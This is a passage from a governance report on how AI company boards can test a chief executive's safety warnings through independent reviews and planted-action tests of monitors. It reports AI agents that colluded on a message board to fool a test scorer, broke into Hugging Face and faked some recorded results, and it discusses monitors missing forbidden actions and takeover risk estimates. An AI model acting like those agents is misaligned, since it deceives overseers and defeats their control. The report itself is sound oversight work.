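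The directors could start by questioning the people who run the monitoring systems and those who measure the pace of research. Each should write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, so that junior staff don't repeat the most senior person's number. Precise questions, such as "How many of last month's alerts did your team investigate within a day?", will produce more useful answers than general ones, such as "Are you comfortable with our monitoring?"

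The board should look through the answers for evidence the executive left out rather than count them as votes, since a lone dissenter may be right and a large majority may share one mistaken assumption. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR interviewed about 15 key staff at Anthropic and that METR's own researchers disagreed about parts of the result. A summary for directors should include disagreements like these because they indicate which further test would be most useful.

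### What the speaker gains and loses

People rarely exaggerate a danger when doing so hurts their own interests, and Amodei's essay hurt his in some ways. It put him at odds with President Trump, who rejected a slowdown, and Anthropic offered outsiders access that would probably reveal embarrassing problems. He also told prospective investors, shortly before they could buy shares, that the company's main product was improving too quickly.

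Amodei also stood to gain. A slower race and stricter rules offer advantages to the company in front, and caution helps Anthropic to hire. He writes that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He presents this as a way to push rivals towards better behaviour, which it may be, but it also makes a reputation for worrying about safety commercially valuable.

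Critics had questioned Amodei's motives long before September. When he published an essay on AI's dangers in January, Quartz wrote that it also read as "a positioning statement". Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the familiar charge that he was protecting his market position, and saw him as someone close to the technology who felt obliged to describe what was coming. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the share listing, but he took Amodei at his word and looked for flaws in his argument. That is the better approach for a board, because an executive can be sincere but mistaken, or can profit from a warning that is correct.

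Rival chief executives' replies add less support than they seem to. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, said OpenAI would also adopt embedded assessors, and called pacing "a primary topic of discussions" at the company in recent weeks. OpenAI's directors could ask for a record of those discussions and what managers decided. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan.

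Outlook India reported that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This is a serious disagreement with Amodei, who wants companies to improve their models more slowly. Withholding models from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed any slowdown, but he sells chips to the companies that would slow down.

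Agreement among rival executives would mean more if each had first checked his own company's data. Their boards could ask for the same measurements METR made at Anthropic to find out whether their companies' models were also improving faster.

### How far a warning should change the board's mind

A frequent warning is weaker evidence than a rare one, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose there are 1,000 boards, each unsure whether its company's safety controls are adequate. At 200 of the companies, the controls are inadequate.

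Suppose first that controls are inadequate at 200 of 1,000 companies, and that an executive warns the board 60 percent of the time when controls are inadequate and 20 percent of the time when they are fine. The boards will hear 120 justified warnings and 160 false alarms. Since 120 of the 280 warnings are justified, a board that hears one should raise its estimate of the chance that controls are inadequate from 20 percent to about 43 percent.

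Now suppose the executive is a worrier who would warn half the time even if the controls were fine. The boards hear the same 120 justified warnings but 400 false alarms, so a warning raises the estimate only to 23 percent. Directors learn very little from his warning, however eloquent he is.

They can learn far more from a test that he doesn't control. Say that the test flags 70 percent of inadequate controls and wrongly flags 10 percent of adequate ones:

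| What the board knows | Controls inadequate | Controls adequate | Chance they are inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| A selective executive has warned it | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| A frequent warner has warned it | 120 | 400 | 23% |
| A frequent warner has warned it, and the test finds a problem | 84 | 40 | 68% |
| A frequent warner has warned it, and the test finds nothing | 36 | 360 | 9% |

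Without a warning, the same test would have moved the estimate from 20 percent to either 64 percent or 8 percent, depending on the result. Once the board has a good test, the frequent warner's opinion barely changes the estimate, although his warning may be why the directors ordered the test. If the control protects against mass casualties, 9 percent is still too high to dismiss the concern.

Amodei warns often. In January he had already published a 38-page essay about the "real danger" of civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), so another general warning from him should change his directors' views only slightly. His advice to slow down is more informative, because he says he had become convinced of it only in the previous few months. Directors should look at what has changed since an executive's last warning and why the executive changed their mind.

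Nobody knows the true error rates of any real executive, but a board can gather some evidence by recording each warning and what happened later. It can estimate a test's error rates more directly. For example, an outside team could secretly plant 100 forbidden actions among the records of a lab's agents and count how many the monitors catch. METR's study measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but not whether its controls were keeping up, so Anthropic would also need a test like this.

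The calculation also assumes that the test and the executive make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same faulty monitoring data, the test will repeat the executive's error and the directors will become far too confident. OpenAI's old board had a similar problem in 2023, when two executives raised concerns but much of the evidence came from one of them.

### What expertise the board needs

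A board needs at least one member who can read a safety test and explain how it might mislead. OpenAI gained one in Christiano. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

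When he joined in September, Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He cautioned that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise or stable model. By 16 November, he was telling a podcast host that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). News reports that month also said he put the risk of a differently worded disaster at about 20 percent. His fellow directors would need to ask which event each estimate refers to and what he assumed about precautions.

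Directors could also examine Christiano's estimate in two parts. He sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year if nobody slows down. If nearly all the danger comes from superintelligence, a takeover risk of more than 10 percent on that path implies a chance of more than 30 percent that people would lose control of it once it existed. A director might accept one of these estimates and doubt the other, and each needs different evidence.

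Christiano's reasons for his growing alarm are more useful to a board than his estimate of about 10%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano cited METR's findings on Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He also said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both companies' systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which he thinks would take at least months. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view. OpenAI's directors can use the company's security records to check his claim about intruders without deciding whether he is right about superintelligence.

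His expertise also creates a risk that the other directors will simply adopt his view. He was already alarmed when he joined the committee, so the board would benefit from a second technical expert who starts out less worried. Other kinds of experience matter too. A former security investigator would know how to trace an intruder or question a nervous witness, and someone who has run clinical trials would know how a badly designed test can make a product look better than it is. Narasimhan, who runs a drug company and sits on Anthropic's safety committee, may be able to ask good questions about a test's design even if he cannot judge the code.

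Specialists will still disagree. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while Christiano thinks this could take anywhere from several months to several years. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate. Mowshowitz adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes its finding more credible.

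A board should not average these forecasts, because they concern different events and deadlines. It can keep a record of who predicted what and give more weight to people whose earlier forecasts came true. It can also ask whether the disagreement affects its decision. If the directors would order better security whether the risk of losing control was 4 percent or 20 percent, they can do so without settling which expert is right.

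## What would a credible independent review of such a warning need?

When a board cannot settle a warning with its own staff and experts, it can ask outsiders to investigate. An independent review examines a specific safety claim, and the executives concerned neither choose nor control the reviewers. AI companies have let outsiders review them several times since the summer of 2026, but none of those reviews fully fits this definition. Two older inquiries into fatal accidents, at BP and NASA, had far more freedom.

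### The Baker Panel at BP

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. That August, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel on safety at its five US refineries. BP agreed, and in October it announced that James Baker, a former US secretary of state, would chair the panel.

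Its eleven members included Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT; Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme; and Glenn Erwin, who worked on refinery safety for the steelworkers' union. Others had retired from senior jobs at DuPont and ConocoPhillips. They knew how refineries and chemical plants work, but they did not depend on BP for their careers.

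BP paid for the review but did not control its conclusions. The panel's job was to examine the company's oversight of safety, its management systems and its culture, while others investigated the cause of the explosion. The panel could therefore ask whether BP's managers and directors would notice the next danger. Its members and staff visited the refineries, interviewed about 700 people, surveyed the workforce and hired technical consultants.

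The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had paid close attention to personal injuries, such as falls, and had treated a declining injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe. Injury rates reveal very little about the risk of an explosion. BP's directors had relied on what managers told them, and the refineries' safety systems worked much less well than the company believed. An AI company's directors could make the same mistake if they saw fewer harmful chatbot answers each quarter and concluded that the company's agents were under control.

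One of the panel's ten recommendations was that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report on the company's progress. BP chose Duane Wilson, who had sat on the panel. Even with the monitor in place, the federal workplace safety regulator proposed an $87 million fine in 2009 for hazards at Texas City that it said BP had failed to fix. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, killed 11 people. It is hard to blame the panel for this, since it had studied only refineries, but BP's board could have asked whether its other divisions had the same weaknesses.

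### The Columbia Accident Investigation Board

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts aboard. NASA set up an investigation board the same day, under a plan it had made after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, chaired the board. Most of its first members were military officers and government officials, and one ran a NASA research centre.

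Members of Congress objected that the board's charter gave NASA too much control. NASA rewrote the charter but still paid for the investigation. The board grew to 13 members, adding Douglas Osheroff, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, and Sally Ride, a former astronaut who had helped investigate the Challenger accident.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had more than 120 staff and help from about 400 NASA engineers. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents, held more than 200 formal interviews and promised witnesses that it would keep their statements confidential.

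Investigators soon suspected a piece of insulating foam that had hit the left wing during the launch. Some NASA managers doubted that something so light could have destroyed a shuttle. When the board had foam fired at a wing panel at the speed of the original impact, the foam tore a hole about 40 centimetres across. The test settled the question more clearly than interviews could have.

The investigation board also learned from emails and meeting records that, while Columbia was still in orbit, engineers had tried several times to get pictures of the damaged wing and managers had not obtained them. It concluded that NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

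The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its main report in August 2003, less than seven months after the accident, with 29 recommendations. NASA was to carry out 15 of them before flying again. In 2005, a separate task group found that NASA had fully met only 12 of those 15. NASA launched the next shuttle that July anyway. A large piece of foam came off again, this time without hitting the shuttle, and NASA did not fly another for almost a year. The task group could publish its doubts, but it had no power to delay the launch.

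### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented outside review of an AI company's safety failure is much smaller. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described what they learned about the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, starting on the evening of 29 July. It invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

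They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That is a fair question, but its answer might make the company look better.

The agreement excluded much of what a board would want to know. The reviewers were not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

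Within those limits, OpenAI gave the reviewers more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. The reviewers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

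Returning gave the reviewers much better evidence. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. If they had published after two days, they would have described a small sample that OpenAI had selected.

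Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about what they could not establish:

- They could not put questions to the research model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7 percent, agents had faked some of the recorded results, though only in small and obvious experiments.
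- They thought it unlikely that agents had altered or deleted messages on the board, but could not rule it out.

The reviewers also had too much to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so they used AI agents to search and summarise them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, put its share of the activity at roughly 5 percent. The reviewers checked what they could by hand and caught a number of errors, but expected that others remained. They did not suggest that the model had concealed anything. Even so, a board should be uneasy when a model involved in an attack helps to analyse the evidence, and it could ask for a second analysis using another company's model.

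OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It let the reviewers publish only thirty extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, while their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. It also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made some changes in response. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

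To their credit, the reviewers disclosed in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. Even an honest reviewer cannot be completely independent if they need the company's permission to do the next review.

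METR had proposed a much fuller kind of investigation. The Decoder reported that it would trace misbehaviour to the training runs that had encouraged it and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledged this could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI underwent a narrower inquiry, and nobody outside the company is known to have carried out the full investigation.

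### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Three are meant to test the alignment of OpenAI's models (whether they behave as their developers intend) or the company's methods for checking it. The fourth is closer to technical help.

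| Assessor | What it will study | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December, without pay |
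| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's assessors will see material outsiders rarely see, such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Apollo can also disclose the conditions it worked under, a right that its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. So if OpenAI refuses a request, readers can at least find out.

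Critics immediately pointed out that the terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's study is also narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

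Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee therefore can't bypass a manager by talking to Apollo in confidence. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

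That rule has a reasonable purpose, since casual remarks can be wrong, but it also lets a company keep true remarks it dislikes out of the report. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it may study at least one of them. This restriction matters even more, because the public might never hear from Transluce about another model like the one that led the Hugging Face break-in.

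However, Transluce explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the committee. The critics paid little attention to this arrangement, but it may be the most useful part of the programme for a board, because it lets at least one group of outsiders tell the directors something that managers would rather leave out.

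Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the talk of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that an investigation is not truly independent if the company that commissioned it has the final say over much of what outsiders may investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

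OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who have not been approved. These points are true, and a limited pilot is better than none. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier.

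Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the programme's four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a more basic problem for a board that has a specific warning to check. If an executive warned that staff were ignoring alerts, no embedded assessor would be responsible for checking whether they were.

### METR inside Anthropic

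Anthropic's programme comes closer to what both companies promised. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Six of them have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The METR researchers still cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

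Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, do narrow studies and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may dispute in public. METR, at the highest level, has similar publishing rights and much wider access.

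These terms are recent and evidently took some bargaining. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits.

Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings but can still remove evidence from METR's reports, as it did with the November report. Its directors should therefore insist on seeing the full version.

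Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Another difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave.

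Six people might be enough to check one precise claim, but Anthropic's management invited these six. If Amodei warned the board about the company's safeguards, he would be relying on reviewers his own company had picked. The trustees' right to approve reviewers of the company's Risk Reports is a better model, and the directors could extend it to any review of an executive's warning.

### What a credible review requires

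These cases, along with WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal, suggest nine requirements. No single review met all of them.

| Requirement | A review that met it | A review that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Directors with no part in the dispute commission it and control the budget | WilmerHale: two new directors hired the firm | Hugging Face review: OpenAI set the dates and had to agree to the questions |
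| A written mandate that covers what the board needs to know | Baker Panel: examined oversight all the way up to BP's board | Hugging Face review: left out the safeguards |
| Reviewers without ties to the company | Columbia board: added outsiders after Congress objected | Goodfire: OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion |
| The skill to run its own tests | Columbia board: fired foam at a wing panel | Hugging Face review: relied on AI agents whose work it could not fully check |
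| Access to systems, records, messages and staff | Columbia board: read engineers' emails | OpenAI's embedded assessors: no internal messaging |
| Protection for witnesses | Columbia board: kept interviews confidential | Apollo's pilot: must involve OpenAI if unapproved staff get in touch |
| Freedom to publish | Columbia board: published a full report | WilmerHale: OpenAI published only a summary |
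| A deadline, with room to extend it | Hugging Face review: grew from two days to six | Baker Panel: took about 15 months, too slow for an AI company |
| A check on what happens afterwards | Baker Panel: led to a five-year monitor | Hugging Face review: could not assess OpenAI's planned repairs |

Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour. But a reviewer that could sell itself for $5 billion has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer, and should not test a disputed warning.

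Witnesses at an AI company may need more protection than the company's ordinary rules provide. California's AI safety act does not expressly protect staff who take a concern to an outside reviewer, so the board should promise in writing that answering the reviewers' questions is part of an employee's job and never a breach of confidentiality. After the dismissals at OpenAI, staff would have good reason to ask for that promise before they talk to the reviewers.

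Companies have been especially reluctant to promise freedom to publish. None of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in December 2025 committed the company to not interfering with outside reviewers' findings. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is a partial commitment of this kind. Access matters more than publication for the board's own decision, because directors can read the full report even if it is unpublished. Publication matters to everyone else, and it makes it harder for the board to ignore the report.

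State legislators have also considered rules for outside auditors, including in Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency from 1 January 2027 before carrying out any AI audit that state law requires, and the public could report an auditor's misconduct. Under the 2025 text of SB 813, state-approved private bodies would instead certify AI developers that met the bodies' standards, and certification would help a developer defend itself against injury claims.

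A register could help a board find auditors and learn about past complaints. Under certification, developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Neither text would require a board to commission a review when its chief executive raises an alarm, so that decision would still be up to the directors.

### Secrecy, speed, privilege and scarce reviewers

Managers can raise four serious objections to a review of this kind.

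A reviewer's report on weak safeguards might teach attackers how to beat them, and leaked training methods could help rivals. The company can reduce both risks by keeping sensitive material on its own premises and computers, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood. The directors can receive the full report while the public gets a redacted version.

Someone other than the company's managers should then judge whether each redaction is necessary. An outside review may not include this step. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw some of the unpublished evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

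Reviewers need secrecy too, because a company that knows exactly which tests are coming can tune its model or its monitors to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores how cryptography and special hardware could let the two sides run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. These methods could be valuable for testing a model, but they would do little for a reviewer who needs to read managers' messages or find out why someone ignored an alert.

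A full investigation might take longer than the gap between two major models, so the reviewers should report in stages. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its first recommendations in April 2003, more than four months before its main report. A company's board that must decide whether to release a model next month can ask for a short letter on that question first and wait longer for the full account of what happened.

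**Legal privilege.** American law lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from a court if their purpose is legal advice. A company that shows those communications to outside reviewers may lose this protection, and a frank report could help people who sue. Lawsuits are a realistic worry, as California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

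But privilege protects less than managers may hope. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach, even though its law firm had commissioned it, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway.

The board can have its lawyers advise it privately on liability while separate reviewers investigate the safeguards without seeing that advice. Most of the logs, test results and ordinary messages the reviewers need are not legal advice anyway. A candid report might still cost the company money in court, but under OpenAI's charter that would be a poor reason for its directors to avoid one.

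Independent reviewers are hard to find because few people can test a frontier model, and many of those who can have worked for an AI company, want to, or depend on one for access. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, a sign of how few qualified reviewers there are.

A review needs only a few such specialists, though. BP's panel mixed people from the oil and chemical industries with experts on nuclear safety and human error, and several of the Columbia board's members had never worked in spaceflight. At an AI company, a security investigator can trace who received an alert, and an auditor can compare a board paper with the original test results. The specialists should disclose their ties, hold no shares in the company or its rivals, and agree not to take a job there for at least a year afterwards. Some will have friends at the company because the field is small. Adding both someone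 who doubts the warning and someone who believes it is better than searching for a specialist with no opinion.

### Terms of reference for a chief executive's warning

Suppose a chief executive tells the board that the company's safeguards are inadequate. When pressed, he says the monitors that watch the company's AI agents can no longer be trusted to catch the newest model if it tries to break out of a test. The directors want to know whether he is right before a release planned in three months.

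The independent members of the safety committee commission the review. The chief executive and anyone who built or runs the monitors give evidence but have no say over the review's team, budget or report. The committee pays the full fee into a separate account at the start so that nobody can cut off the money halfway through. Only the committee can end the review early, and it must publish its reasons if it does.

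**Questions.** The reviewers answer five:

1. What share of forbidden actions do the monitors catch, for the newest model and for last year's?
2. When the monitors raise an alert, how quickly do staff look at it, and what do they do?
3. Who already knew about any weakness, when did they learn of it, and whom did they tell?
4. Do the safety framework, the release plan or the company's public statements assume that the monitors work better than they do?
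5. What would fix the problem, how long would it take, and how could the company limit the danger in the meantime?

The reviewers may add a question if the evidence calls for one, and they must tell the committee but do not need its permission. This rule would have let METR and Redwood look into what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May.

A review team of eight would be enough for a claim this narrow: a chair who has led accident investigations, three AI researchers, two security investigators, an auditor and a lawyer who works only for the reviewers. At least one researcher should start out doubting the chief executive's claim. The committee publishes the reviewers' names, fees and ties to the industry.

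**Access.** The reviewers get:

- the newest model and last year's, including any version that only staff use, with the freedom to run their own tests;
- the models' unedited reasoning and the full logs of training runs and tests for the past twelve months;
- the monitors' settings and every alert, including those that staff dismissed;
- messages about the monitors on the company's internal systems, including those of senior executives;
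- everything the board and its committees received on the subject;
- private interviews with anyone they choose, and a confidential address to which any employee can write.

If managers refuse a request, the committee decides within two working days. The reviewers list every refusal in their report.

**Timetable.** The review takes eight weeks, about half the usual gap between major models:

| When | What the reviewers do | What the committee gets |
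|---|---|---|
| First 48 hours | Secure the logs and messages before anyone can delete them | Confirmation that the records are safe |
| Week 1 | Interview the chief executive and the monitoring staff separately | The claim in words precise enough to test |
| Weeks 2–3 | Plant forbidden actions among the agents' records and count how many the monitors catch | A short letter on whether there is an immediate danger |
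| Weeks 4–5 | Follow past alerts from the monitors to the managers and the board | A list of alerts that went no further, and why |
| Week 6 | Show the draft to the chief executive and anyone it criticises, who have five working days to correct errors | The draft, with their replies attached |
| Week 7 | Finish the report | The full report, without redactions |
| Week 8 | Settle the redactions | The public version |
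| Three and six months later | Repeat the planted tests and check each recommendation | A progress report, also published |

The committee can draw firmer conclusions if the reviewers plant more actions. If they plant 300 and the monitors catch all of them, the reviewers can be about 95 percent confident that the monitors miss fewer than 1 in 100 actions of that kind. If they plant 30 and the monitors catch all of them, the same confidence rules out only miss rates above roughly 1 in 10. If the monitors miss 60 of the 300, the true miss rate is probably between 15 and 25 percent, and the chief executive has a strong case.

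These figures apply only to the kinds of action the reviewers thought to plant. The agents at OpenAI invented a message board that their testers had not expected. The team should therefore save part of its time to put the newest model in a sealed network and let it look for its own ways past the monitors.

The reviewers write the public version of their report. Managers can ask for redactions on a short list of grounds. The reviewers' chair rules on these requests, and the chair's decision can be appealed to the committee.

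| Public | Directors only | Reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| The questions, the team, its fees and its ties | Exact ways to get past the monitors, until the company has fixed them | Witnesses' names, unless they agree to disclosure |
| Whether the evidence supports the chief executive's claim, and how strongly | Details of model design and training | Notes and recordings of interviews |
| The monitors' miss rates, rounded if necessary | The unredacted messages that the report relies on | Test material that the reviewers will use again |
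| The recommendations, the company's reply and a list of what was withheld and why | Unreleased models' full test results | |

Before the directors know what the review will find, they should agree to publish its report. If the monitors work well, the chief executive may be embarrassed, but staff and investors who heard his warning need to know that too. If the monitors work badly, managers will have strong reasons to delay the report, and by then it will be too late to negotiate the terms of publication.

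## What can a board do once it accepts the warning?

Suppose the reviewers confirm the chief executive's warning. The monitors miss about a fifth of forbidden actions, and the new model is due out in a month. The directors have to choose a remedy. The chief executive has probably proposed one, but it could be the wrong one even though he was right about the danger.

### Six possible responses

| Response | Main cost | How it could fail |
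|---|---|---|
| Ask for more evidence | A few weeks of staff time | Managers keep the question open until after the release |
| Attach conditions to the work | Computing power, slower research and irritated customers | Managers decide for themselves that they have met the conditions |
| Delay or halt a release | Lost sales, and users wait longer for something useful | Staff go on using the model inside the company, where it can still do harm |
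| Stop a training run | Idle hardware and delays to later models | The run restarts before anyone has fixed the problem |
| Tell regulators or the public | Lawsuits, a lower share price and less control over what happens next | Officials do nothing, or do too much |
| Replace executives | Months of disruption | Staff and investors force the board to reverse itself, as at OpenAI in 2023 |

The order is rough, since calling a regulator can be less disruptive than a month's delay. A board can also combine several of these steps. Asking for more evidence is a real response only if the directors set a deadline and decide what happens to the release if they get no answer.

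Setting conditions lets useful work continue, as with OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A board could set a minimum refusal rate. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model itself, so directors would also want to know how many of those the other safeguards stopped.

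Directors can attach conditions to training too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A board could make this a rule and require someone outside the research team to accept the documentation. Conditions cost money, however. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

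A board may be right to tell the government when the danger extends beyond the company. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. But a board can't control what officials do with the information. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 earlier that summer showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight.

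Replacing an executive makes sense if that person caused the danger or refuses to carry out the board's decision. Replacing one who only reported the problem would be a mistake, because it would discourage other executives from reporting problems.

### Who decided on the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. None of the public accounts described here credits a board or a board committee with any of these decisions:

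| Decision | Who announced or explained it | Known role of the board | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | Sam Altman and the company | None | OpenAI had strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | Altman and the company | None | New safety and security requirements were in place by 28 August |
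| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models in late September | The company | None | OpenAI had fixed newly found flaws and blocked internet access by 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems | None | Apparently still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training, disclosed 31 August | The company | Not public | Not public |

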